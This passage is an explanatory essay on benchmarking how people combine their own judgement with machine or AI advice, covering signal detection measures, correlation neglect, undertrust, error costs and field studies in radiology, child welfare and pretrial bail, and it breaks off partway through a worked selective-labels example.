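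In many jobs people have to detect something, such as a tumour in a scan or a knife in a bag. Researchers describe performance in these tasks by the hit rate, the share of real targets that a person reports, and the false alarm rate, the share of empty cases in which they report one. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). To calculate it, researchers convert each rate to a z-score, the corresponding point on a normal curve, and subtract the false alarm score from the hit score. Someone with 82% hits and 14% false alarms has a d′ of about 2, and someone guessing has a d′ of 0.

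Suppose a person has a sensitivity of 1.5 and a machine has one of 2.0. If their errors are independent, the best possible combination is the square root of the summed squares:

√(1.5² + 2.0²) = √6.25 = 2.5.

If targets are present in half the cases and neither the person nor the machine favours one answer, these sensitivities correspond to 77% correct for the person, 84% for the machine and 89% for the two together. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, take this optimum from earlier work by Sorkin and Dai. To reach it, the person has to know how strong the machine's evidence is in each case and give more weight to whichever of the two is more sensitive. But the exact weights matter little, because equal weights would still give a sensitivity of 2.47.

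Most machines output only yes or no, which discards some of the evidence. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives Meyer and Kuchar's approximation of the limit for these machines, √(p² + m² − 0.3·p·m), where p and m are the sensitivities of the person and the machine. In the example, the limit drops from 2.5 to about 2.3. The approximation assumes that the designers set the machine's threshold for a yes to suit the person and machine together, so the limit may be lower for a real product.

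Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with these limits in three experiments. They asked 113 people at Flinders University in Australia whether images of random dots contained more orange or more blue. An automated aid gave its verdict before each image appeared. Participants knew it was right 93% of the time, and they learned after each answer whether they had been correct. They got about 84% right alone and 90% right with the aid, so they would have done better by copying it.

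Bartlett and McCarley also calculated the sensitivity participants would have had with seven fixed ways of combining the two judgements. The table shows how much higher each result is than participants' actual sensitivity with the aid.

| Way of combining the judgements | Difference in d′ |
|---|---|
| Weight the evidence by each side's sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Give both sides' evidence equal weight | +0.92 |
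| Make the best use of a yes/no answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" if either side does | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the more sensitive side | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid on a random 93% of cases | +0.11 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Toss a coin over every disagreement | −0.27 |

The aid raised sensitivity by 0.54 on average, so participants got roughly a third of the possible benefit. One explanation that fits the data is that participants under-relied on the aid, becoming more willing to answer "orange" when it did, but only by about half as much as they should have. The data fit equally well if each participant deferred to the aid at their own fixed rate. Bartlett and McCarley think this second explanation is less plausible, because the rates would have to be spread evenly between never deferring and always deferring.

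Participants also seem to have ignored useful information. In two of the experiments the aid showed how strong its evidence was, and in the other it didn't, but people benefited about equally from it in all three. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this part of the shortfall looks like discrimination loss, since the strength of the evidence would have shown people when to doubt the aid. (Random dots are an artificial task, but *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also finds that people make suboptimal use of an aid.)

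The square-root formula overestimates the sensitivity a person and a machine can reach together when they tend to make errors on the same images. For example, two identical copies of a machine with a sensitivity of 2.0 have a combined sensitivity of 2.0, but the formula gives 2.8. The aid in the dot experiments drew its evidence at random, so its errors were independent of the participants'. A real aid that analyzes the same scan as the radiologist probably shares some of the radiologist's errors, so a researcher who applies the formula will overstate how badly radiologists use the aid.

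People can come close to the benchmark simply because their aid is poor. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people's use of an aid was nearly optimal when the aid was close to chance and became very inefficient as the aid improved. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, explains that the best way to use a worthless aid is to ignore it. For example, a person with a sensitivity of 2.0 who ignores every aid loses almost nothing when the aid is right 60% of the time, because the best possible combined sensitivity is about 2.06. When the aid is right 93% of the time, the best possible sensitivity is 3.6, and the same behaviour loses 1.6. A fair comparison between two groups of users therefore needs aids of similar quality.

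Signal detection theory can also score the use of advice directly. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* treats right advice as the target and agreement as the response. Sensitivity then measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and c measures their bias towards agreeing, with negative values for people who lean towards the machine. In the 34 disagreements over X-rays, the person accepted 12 of 22 right answers and 6 of 12 wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.11 and a bias of −0.06, or practically no bias. The right standard here is a negative bias, because the machine was right in 22 of the 34 disagreements. If right answers are equally valuable on both sides, the best bias is the natural logarithm of 12/22, divided by the sensitivity. This comes to about −5, which means that someone who can barely tell right advice from wrong should agree with this machine practically every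 time.

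## Fitting the standard to the real setting

In the X-ray example, the person followed the machine in 18 of 34 disagreements and the ideal decision-maker would have followed it in 24, so the person used the machine too little. That verdict applies to the patients, staff and machine that produced the numbers. Another hospital needs a calibrated baseline, which is a standard of correct use with inputs estimated for that hospital. The inputs are the error rates of the person and the machine, the overlap in their information, the ground truth, the seriousness of each kind of error and the effort of checking. A wrong value for any of these can change the verdict, and for some it can make under-use look like over-use.

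### Error rates on the cases people meet

Suppose a second hospital treats many patients with metal implants, so that 24 of its 34 disagreements between the person and the machine involve an implant. Both are as accurate as before on each kind of patient. The ideal decision-maker now follows the machine only in the 10 disagreements without an implant, so someone who follows it 18 times relies on it too much. Following the machine in every disagreement would give about 13 right answers out of 34, while ignoring it would give 21.

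The baseline also depends on the person. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 professional radiologists with an AI that estimates the probability of disease from a chest X-ray. The AI was better than 78% of them at telling sick patients from healthy ones. If each radiologist had to rely on either their own judgment or the AI's for every case, most should have chosen the AI's, but the best fifth should have chosen their own. A single baseline for the whole group would therefore require the best radiologists to defer to an AI that performs worse than they do.

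Error rates also go out of date when the developer updates the machine. Suppose a new version correctly reads the eight implant X-rays that only the person used to get right, but misses six X-rays without implants that the old version got right and the person gets wrong. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. Someone who follows the machine except on patients with implants used to score 86 and now scores 80. Four of the six lost points are unavoidable, because the new version shares more of the person's mistakes and even the ideal decision-maker can score only 82. The other two are lost because the person still overrides the machine on implants out of habit, although the machine is now right in both of the remaining disagreements about them.

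*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Bansal and others, which showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but the people using it less accurate, because they rely on it too much. After an update, a hospital therefore needs to measure the disagreements again, as well as the new version's overall accuracy.

### Evidence that the person and the machine share

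Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray triples the odds, and the absence of a cough divides them by four, so they end up at 3 to 4 (a probability of 43%). An AI that has only the X-ray then reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of pneumonia. The doctor has already taken the shadow into account, so the report adds nothing. But a doctor who treats it as new evidence will triple the odds again, to 9 to 4 (69%), and change the diagnosis.

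Economists use the term correlation neglect for this mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share some of the same evidence. Distrust of the AI can partly cancel the mistake. If the doctor gives the AI's report a quarter of its weight, multiplying the odds by the fourth root of 3 instead of by 3, the odds stay just below even and the diagnosis doesn't change.

Amin and colleagues describe the effect of AI advice as the gain a person would get from combining the AI's information perfectly with their own, minus the loss from combining them badly. Advice does harm when the loss is larger than the gain. The possible gain can be zero for a very accurate AI if it only repeats what the person knows. It can also be large for an AI that is of little use alone. With a rare disease, for example, the doctor's evidence and the AI's may each be too weak to justify treatment but strong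 enough together.

They also cite a proof by Peng and others that, except under restrictive conditions, nobody can be sure of improving on both the person's and the machine's predictions without data on how the two are related. So a hospital can't derive a baseline from the vendor's accuracy figure and its own error statistics. It needs the person's and the machine's answers to the same cases.

The same six researchers later developed the idea into a model that they could fit to data. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the truth is yes or no, and the person and the AI each hold a number of clues. Each side adds up its clues into log odds, which are positive if they favour yes. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. Each side also has a capability, which measures the strength of its evidence: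 a side with capability *c* is right with probability Φ(√(*c*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person multiplies each side's log odds by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the sum is positive. With *p* and *m* for the capabilities of the person and the machine, the ideal weights are

own evidence: (*p* − *m*λ) / (*p* − *m*λ²)

AI's evidence: *p*(1 − λ) / (*p* − *m*λ²).

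Without overlap, both weights are 1. If the two sides are equally capable and half of the evidence overlaps, both are 2/3.

People can depart from these weights in two ways. They may underestimate the overlap, and they may multiply the AI's weight by a factor that Kong and colleagues call trust, where 1 means no discount. The table applies Kong and colleagues' formulas to someone who is right 76% of the time without the AI and doesn't notice the overlap at all.

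| Overlap | Trust | The AI makes the person worse if its accuracy is below | The AI alone beats the pair if its accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | (never) | 82% |
| 50% | 0.5 | (never) | 80% |
| 90% | 1 | 74% | 77% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 71% | 77% |

Lower trust protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, but it also means that a strong AI overtakes the pair sooner. Full trust is therefore the wrong target for some people who double-count. (The formulas assume that yes and no are equally likely at the start and that the evidence follows a normal distribution.)

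Kong and colleagues split the accuracy that people lose, compared with the ideal, into a loss from neglecting the overlap and a loss from undertrust. Suppose the person is right 76% of the time, the AI 84%, and the overlap is 30%. With the ideal weights, the two together would be right 85.3% of the time. If the person ignores the overlap but trusts the AI fully, accuracy is 85.0%, so double-counting lowers it by 0.3 points. If the person also reduces trust to a quarter, accuracy falls to 81.3%, so undertrust lowers it by another 3.7 points. The loss from undertrust can be negative when distrust cancels some of the double-counting, as it did for the doctor.

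Distinguishing undertrust from double-counting matters because the remedies differ. A developer can reduce double-counting by training the AI on what people tend to miss, while reducing undertrust requires changing the users. Kong and colleagues attribute Guo and colleagues' reliance loss to undertrust and their discrimination loss to people's neglect of overlap. The second match is only approximate, since a radiologist who forgets that implants cause the machine to make errors will follow it on the wrong cases without counting anything twice.

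### Two experiments with an ideal weight

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which people recruited online answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They used 2,199 answers from people who first answered alone and then talked to one of two AI models, GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
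|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Change if a simulated rule chooses between the two answers | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

People treated GPT-4o and Llama almost identically. Given the same combination of right or wrong first answers and advice, they ended up right about equally often with either model. But they used GPT-4o too little, since it scored higher alone than they did with its help, and used Llama about the right amount, since its score alone was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. A researcher who applied one model's baseline to the other would therefore misjudge whether people were using it appropriately.

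The simulated rule picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's success rate on that question. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, while the workers followed it in 70%. Copying GPT-4o every time would have gained 3.3 points, more than the rule did. For Llama, better-calibrated trust recovers almost nothing, according to the paper's abstract, and the rule did slightly worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule couldn't.

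They also estimate that people gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the ideal weight (95% CI 0.246 to 0.322). But they measure that evidence by the AI's success rate over up to 50 attempts at each question, while the workers saw only their own conversation with it. Part of the shortfall may therefore reflect information the workers didn't have. The finding that people underused GPT-4o is better supported, because it also follows from the comparison with GPT-4o alone.

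We can learn much less from the data about double-counting. One method gives an overlap of 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, and another gives 7% and 13%, so we can't tell which model overlaps more with the workers. By the second method, which Kong and colleagues prefer, the overlap is about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. If these estimates are right, a single baseline would be wrong for at least one of the three subjects.

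Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of double-counting. Their radiologists judged X-rays with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Some judged the same patients' X-rays both with and without the AI, so the researchers could estimate what a Bayesian (someone who combines all the evidence by the rules of probability) would have concluded from the radiologist's unaided opinion and the AI's prediction. They compared this estimate with what the radiologist reported after seeing the prediction.

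Seeing the AI's predictions moved radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to those predictions but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Undertrust alone can't explain the harm, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough will still do at least as well as without the advice. Double-counting the evidence that the radiologist and the AI share can explain it, because that can push people too far or in the wrong direction. In the best-fitting model, radiologists ignored this overlap and gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88.

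The weight of 0.26 is close to the 0.285 from ChatBench, but the two measure slightly different things. The 0.26 assumes that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as entirely new. When Agarwal and colleagues assume instead that radiologists allow for everything they share with the AI, including opinions on other conditions in the same patient, the estimate doubles to 0.53. This version fits the data worse, but it still shows radiologists giving the AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds underweighting. That finding is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the effect depends on what the researcher assumes about overlap.

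### What counts as the right answer

Estimating an error rate requires knowing the right answers, and often there is no sure way to find them. Most conditions that radiologists look for on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists for the probability of each condition and counted a condition as present if their average was above 50%. Alternative yes/no standards, such as one with a threshold of 30%, agreed with this one in at least 88.9% of cases, and the main results held.

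Whether wrong labels change the verdict depends mostly on where they are. In a yes/no task, correcting a label in a disagreement moves a win from one side to the other. If 11% of the labels in our 34 disagreements are wrong at random, the machine's 22 wins become about 21, which changes little. But if six of the machine's wins are labelling errors and none of the person's are, the score goes from 22–12 to 16–18, and someone who had to choose one side should choose the person. Labels from a panel of experts can instead err in the person's favour. If an AI detects something that radiologists generally miss, the panel will mark the AI wrong and the participants right.

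In *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) describe three sources of a related problem they call outcome measurement error, a gap between the outcome a machine predicts and the one the decision-maker cares about.

The outcome a tool predicts may be a poor proxy for what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. A program that predicts re-arrest often gives young defendants high scores, because young people are re-arrested more. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider the young less culpable. A researcher who scores these decisions against re-arrest will report under-reliance and may recommend training that makes judges ignore culpability. Similarly, a tool for child welfare workers in Allegheny County predicts whether a child will be in foster care within two years. Some workers have overridden it partly because they were concerned with the child's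 immediate safety.

The second source is that decisions change outcomes. If a warning leads a social worker to arrange help for a family and the child stays safe, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records, and following it will look like over-reliance.

The third is that past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank learns whether applicants default only if it lends to them. If the machine would have accepted applicants whom loan officers rejected, there is no record of whether they would have repaid. A baseline estimated from the remaining cases covers only applicants whom officers accepted, and the machine may perform better or worse on the others.

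Guerdan and colleagues make an argument but don't measure how often these problems reverse a verdict of over-use or under-use. A poor proxy also doesn't prove that the person who overrides the machine is right. A judge may release a young defendant because of reduced culpability and still badly misjudge the risk. A researcher should ask the decision-makers beforehand what they are trying to achieve, then repeat the calculation with a second measure of that outcome. If the verdict changes, neither result should be the basis for training staff.

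### The costs of different errors

The re-arrest example showed that under-use can become over-use when one kind of error is worse than the other. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, someone should act on a possible disease when the odds that it is present exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, they should act when the probability of disease is above 10%.

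For the X-rays, suppose the machine reports disease in half of the disagreements of each kind and is equally reliable whichever answer it gives. When the person reports disease on an X-ray without an implant and the machine doesn't, the machine is right five times out of six. That leaves a 17% chance of disease, which is above the 10% threshold, so the patient needs a follow-up. When the machine alone reports disease in a patient with an implant, it is right only one time in five, but that 20% chance is also above the threshold. The best policy is therefore to follow up whenever either the person or the machine reports disease. That means following the machine in 17 of the 34 disagreements, one fewer than the person did.

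The person therefore under-used the machine's advice if neither error is more than five times as bad as the other. If one error is more than five times as bad, the person followed the advice slightly too often.

Someone has to choose the ratio. Agarwal and colleagues let it differ between radiologists and plan to estimate it from their follow-up recommendations. This describes how radiologists weigh errors, which may not be how they should. If a radiologist recommends follow-ups out of fear of being sued, anyone using the estimate will mistake that fear for a view about what is good for patients. Radiologists will also rarely be classed as too cautious, because the standard is derived from the same behaviour it is used to judge. A developer who sets the machine's alarm threshold also chooses a ratio, often without telling the users.

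The hospital or court that is responsible for the consequences is a better choice to set the number, preferably after consulting the people who would suffer from the errors. If it can't settle on one, the researcher can report the range of values for which the verdict holds. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues leave the monetary value of a missed diagnosis open and work out the best division of labour for a range of values.

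### The effort of checking

So far, we have assumed that looking at a case takes no time or effort. In the X-ray example, looking at every image and making ideal use of the advice gains six right answers per 100 cases over copying the machine. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if the time and effort spent on each case are worth less than 6% of the value of a right answer. If they are worth more, it is rational to always follow the machine.

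Agarwal and colleagues paid between $7.50 and $13 per reading to the companies that supplied most of their radiologists. At $10 a reading, checking is worthwhile if one more right answer is worth more than about $167. A hospital would pay that to avoid missing a serious disease, but a company that labels holiday photos would not. The most a check can cost and still be worthwhile also depends on which cases are checked and how good the machine is. If people already have a first answer and need to check only the 34 disagreements, the limit is 0.18 of the value of a right answer per check. If the machine improves until checking gains only one right answer in 100, the limit for checking every case falls to 0.01.

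There is good evidence that the effort of checking advice affects how people use it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Participants could solve the maze themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. In easy mazes, explanations didn't reduce how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes they did, because following an explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check and higher pay for right answers each reduced this overreliance further.

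Vasconcelos and colleagues use this to explain why AI explanations had failed in earlier experiments. If an AI explains its answer to a reading comprehension question in a paragraph that takes as long to check as the original text, people gain nothing by checking the explanation. Their results show that people adjust to effort and rewards in the expected direction, but not that people check the right amount. Showing that would require putting a value on the participants' effort and comparing it with the accuracy they gained. Vasconcelos and colleagues also use the common rule for over-reliance, although some of the wrong answers were reasonable to accept by a standard that includes effort.

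A baseline that includes effort must specify whose effort and whose benefit it counts. For a worker on a flat fee, copying the machine's advice may be rational even when it seriously harms the patient. A baseline for judging the worker's choices should use the worker's effort and pay, while one for judging the hospital's system should use wages and harm to patients. If the worker meets the first standard but not the second, the hospital should change the pay or make checking easier, because telling the worker to be more careful is unlikely to help for long.

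### Is the ideal decision-maker a fair standard?

People rarely know the machine's error rate or how much of its evidence they already have. The ideal decision-maker knows both, so it seems unfair to call people irrational for falling short. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reason badly or reason well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. In either case, the gap from the ideal measures how much better their decisions could have been.

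The objection does hold against a researcher who uses the gap to blame people. A radiologist can't exploit the machine's weakness on implants if nobody has told them about it. The fair standard for that radiologist is the lower benchmark of 80, and the six-point gap between that and 86 is the value of telling them. Reporting both benchmarks separates the effect of missing information from poor use of the information people had. Participants in the radiology experiment had some information, because they had seen figures on the AI's performance and its output for 50 example patients, but examples of output don't necessarily reveal where a machine fails.

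The ideal decision-maker can also be based on too little information. The simulated rule for Llama had less information than the workers and performed worse. If a researcher had used that rule as the standard, the workers would have seemed to misuse the AI when they had read its answer and rightly rejected it.

A hospital also has to decide what to do if its staff can't learn to combine evidence properly. Agarwal and colleagues find that, given how radiologists currently use AI, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI. They also find that many more cases should go to both together if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The Bayesian standard is therefore useful for estimating what training might achieve, but a poor guide to assigning cases now.

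Another objection is that some duties aren't payoffs. A judge has to hear the defendant and give reasons for the sentence, even if a program that did neither would make fewer errors. It is better to treat such a duty as a limit on what the ideal decision-maker may do. The ideal decision-maker then chooses the best permitted option, and always copying the machine isn't permitted. Assigning a large penalty to every unheard defendant would instead imply that enough extra accuracy could justify not listening, which the objector denies.

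This also lets us measure how much a duty lowers the benchmark. Suppose the hospital forbids its staff to take the machine's answer unless they can give a reason of their own, and they can find one in only half of the disagreements without an implant, regardless of who is right. The benchmark falls from 86 to 78. The hospital may think that eight more errors per 100 cases are too many, while a court might accept them in exchange for reasoned judgment. A researcher who ignored the rule would record the same eight errors as under-reliance and blame the staff for obeying it. However, we cannot tell from any benchmark of this kind whether a judge really listened, since one who sits through every hearing and then always copies the program has formally met the duty.

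The last objection is that researchers may overfit the baseline if they estimate it from the same decisions they use it to judge. Kong and colleagues guard against this by testing their rule on disagreements they didn't use to fit it. They also fix in advance how much better the AI's answer must appear before the rule selects it. But neither precaution makes up for a small sample or shows that results from online workers apply to radiologists.

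A sample of 100 cases can be too small even for the simplest baseline. The machine was right in 22 of our 34 disagreements (65%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 79%. We therefore can't rule out that the person is right more often when the two disagree, in which case someone who knows only how often each is right should never follow the machine. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of this size, a researcher would need about 90 disagreements, or roughly 260 cases like these. Separate baselines for patients with and without implants would require more cases, and the researcher would have to collect new cases after any update that changed the machine's errors.

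## From a measured rate to consequences in practice

A baseline that suits a hospital shows whether its staff use a machine too much or too little. Before buying the machine, the hospital also needs to know how many patients the machine will help and how many it will harm. The hospital can estimate both numbers from a study by multiplying several quantities together, but most of these quantities will be different in the hospital, and some are hard to observe anywhere.

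### Multiplying through the chain

The machine is wrong on 20% of the 100 X-rays. The person alone is right in 60% of those cases, but switches to the machine's wrong answer in half of the cases they had right. This gives 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6 induced errors per 100 cases. The same calculation gives the number of corrected errors, using the cases where the machine is right and the person alone is wrong.

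Suppose the hospital's machine is wrong on 2% of cases instead of 20%, and nothing else changes.

| | Study | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Person right when the machine is wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Person then switches to the wrong answer | 50% | 50% |
| **Induced errors per 100 cases** | **6** | **0.6** |
| Machine right | 80% | 98% |
| Person wrong when the machine is right | 27.5% | 27.5% |
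| Person then switches to the right answer | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| **Corrected errors per 100 cases** | **12** | **14.7** |
| **Errors the person keeps despite right advice, per 100 cases** | **10** | **12.3** |

People behave identically in the two columns. In the study, the machine stops being worth using when an induced error does more than twice as much harm as a corrected error prevents. In the hospital, that happens only when an induced error does more than about 24 times as much. A newspaper could truthfully report in both cases that people gave up half of their right answers when the machine contradicted them.

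The last row shows the harm from under-use. In the hospital, for every error the machine induces, people keep about 20 that it could have corrected. Suppose a training course makes staff more sceptical, so that they switch to the machine's answer half as often, whether the advice is good or bad. For every 100 cases, the course prevents 0.3 induced errors but loses more than 7 corrections.

Some errors do no harm because somebody catches them later, which reduces both the benefit and the harm of using the machine. If a second radiologist would have caught half of the first one's ordinary mistakes anyway, only half of the machine's corrections matter. The second radiologist may be worse at catching induced errors, having seen the same misleading mark on the image. If they catch a quarter of those, the study's 6 induced errors become 4.5 and its 12 corrected errors become 6. The machine then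 stops being worth using when an induced error is 1.3 times as harmful as an ordinary one, instead of twice as harmful. A second check therefore protects patients from the machine's mistakes only to the extent that it is independent of the machine.

### When other things change too

The weakest part of the projection is the assumption that nothing else changes. People who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it, and the experiments on automation failures and reliable aids suggest that they do check less. But a machine that is wrong on only 2% of cases probably fails on unusually hard ones, where the person would often have been wrong too. The table starts from the hospital's 2% error rate and changes one assumption at a time.

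| Assumption | Induced per 100 | Corrected per 100 | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People behave as in the study | 0.6 | 14.7 | 24 |
| People never resist wrong advice | 1.2 | 14.7 | 12 |
| People follow all advice, right or wrong | 1.2 | 27.0 | 22 |
| People would have been right in only 30% of the cases the machine gets wrong | 0.3 | 14.7 | 49 |

Even a complete loss of vigilance only doubles the induced errors, because a machine that is wrong in 2 of 100 cases can mislead its users at most twice. It can still distract them, as the false prompts in mammography did. This limit makes the projection fairly robust if all errors are about equally serious, but much less so if the two remaining errors are the dangerous ones. A hospital should therefore find out which cases make up the 2% before it pays for a better estimate of the switch rate.

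The switch rate can also depend on the direction of the error. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human mistakes. Judges tended to follow the recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were too harsh. An average of the two rates would give the wrong forecast for a tool that errs mostly in one direction.

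The way advice is presented also affects how people respond to it. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that judges' bail decisions changed when recommendations accompanied an algorithm's risk predictions, even though the predictions stayed the same. So a study in which people see only a probability may not predict how they will respond to a product that displays the same probability with the word "detain" next to it.

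### Alerts and automated readings

Hospitals often record each time a doctor dismisses a medication alert, but these records are easy to misread as a measure of under-use. Suppose doctors override 90 of 100 alerts, and reviewers judge 80 of those overrides appropriate. Then 89% of the overrides were appropriate, but the doctors still dismissed at least half of the good alerts, because they wrongly dismissed 10 and accepted at most 10.

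A high override rate can also be correct. With the sepsis program Sánchez describes, a clinician could have dismissed 88 in 100 alerts without making a mistake. The override log would also omit the sepsis cases the program missed, because there is nothing to override when no alert appears.

Reviewers must also avoid grading by hindsight, for example by calling an override inappropriate only because the patient later had a bad reaction to the drug.

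*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), an article on language models in medicine, summarises two studies of incorrect machine advice. In one, erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. In the other, software wrongly labelled electrocardiograms as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

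The electrocardiogram study goes one step further than most experiments by tracking whether an accepted error led to treatment. If both percentages refer to all the wrong readings, then for every 100 wrong readings, about 25 were accepted and 10 patients took drugs they didn't need. If the study had stopped at the diagnosis, it would have counted about 25 harms, more than twice as many.

But these percentages don't show how many of the 25 readings the clinicians would have got wrong without the software, so 25 is an upper limit on the errors the software induced. They also leave out patients whose atrial fibrillation the software found and a busy doctor would have missed. A hospital deciding whether to switch the software off would also need to know how many such patients there are and how often readings are wrong overall.

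### A child-welfare score that was wrong by accident

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study errors that researchers couldn't ethically plant in decisions about real children. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and the software marked the cases with the highest risk of removal from home as "mandatory" investigations. Staff could decline these only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the inputs, so some staff had seen the wrong score.

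The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigated as many as its resources allowed. But the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71% among cases that the correctly calculated score would have marked as mandatory, so staff were using the score to choose cases. They did not always follow it, though. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen showed as mandatory, and 57% of those that it showed as mandatory by mistake.

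Staff investigated 57 of every 100 families flagged by mistake, but they would have investigated many of them anyway. If these families were no riskier than average, staff would have investigated about 45 of the 100 without a flag, so the fault caused about 12 of the investigations. The true number is probably lower, because most of the miscalculations were small and a case just below the threshold is still high-risk.

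Staff did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests staff had picked the right families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that people can catch a machine's errors. That is a fair reading, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Staff could listen to the call and look up the correct records, so they had access to the information that the software had garbled. Users have no such clue when a model makes a bad prediction from correct data. The staff had also learned the job before the score was introduced. Part of the pattern would also appear if they gave the score little weight and mostly judged the call, since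 a family at high risk sounds worrying whatever the score.

"Wrong" here means that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced. The model itself may have been mistaken about a family whether or not the displayed score was correct. Because the study examines real past decisions, nobody knows what the same worker would have done if the same call had come with a correct score.

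### When a changed decision changes nothing

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides a cleaner comparison. Its judges decide whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released before trial (cash bail) or only sign a promise to return. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. This program scores the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

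*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and others, 2020) found that the scores had little overall effect on decisions in the preliminary data, though they may have made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and others, 2024) reports the final results, in which the scores moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, judges released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't.

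In the hearings with scores, 28% of people committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the hearings without scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in this county, and bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. In the X-ray example, we assumed that a better decision leads to a better result, but here that also depends on whether the decision changes behaviour. If judges impose bail on 13 more people out of 100 and it deters 5% of them, they prevent 0.65 offences. A trial would need about 70,000 such people in each group to detect a difference this small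 reliably. The result therefore can't rule out a tiny benefit, but it does rule out one large enough to justify much effort to make judges follow the scores more closely.

Other courts seem to have had similar experiences. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

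Counting induced and corrected errors is harder in a court than in an X-ray study. Suppose a judge was going to release someone, but sees a high score and detains them instead. The score corrected an error if that person would have committed a crime after release, and induced one if not. Nobody can find out which, because the person is in jail. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes we can observe, as with the bank's rejected loan applicants.

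*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows, with data from the same trial, that random assignment solves part of the problem. The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers and the simplifying assumption that bail always means detention.

| Per 100 cases | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| People the judge detains | 25 | 27 |
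| People the judge releases who then offend | 18 | 16 |

Let *q* be the number of people per 100 who would offend if released. We don't know *q*, but it should be the same in both groups because people were assigned to them by lottery.

1. Without the score, the judge wrongly releases 18 people.
2. The other *q* − 18 potential offenders must be among the 25 people in jail.
3. The judge has therefore wrongly detained 25 − (*q* − 18) = 43 − *q* people.
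4. The total number of errors is 18 + 43 − *q* = 61 − *q*.
5. With the score, the same steps give 59 − *q*.

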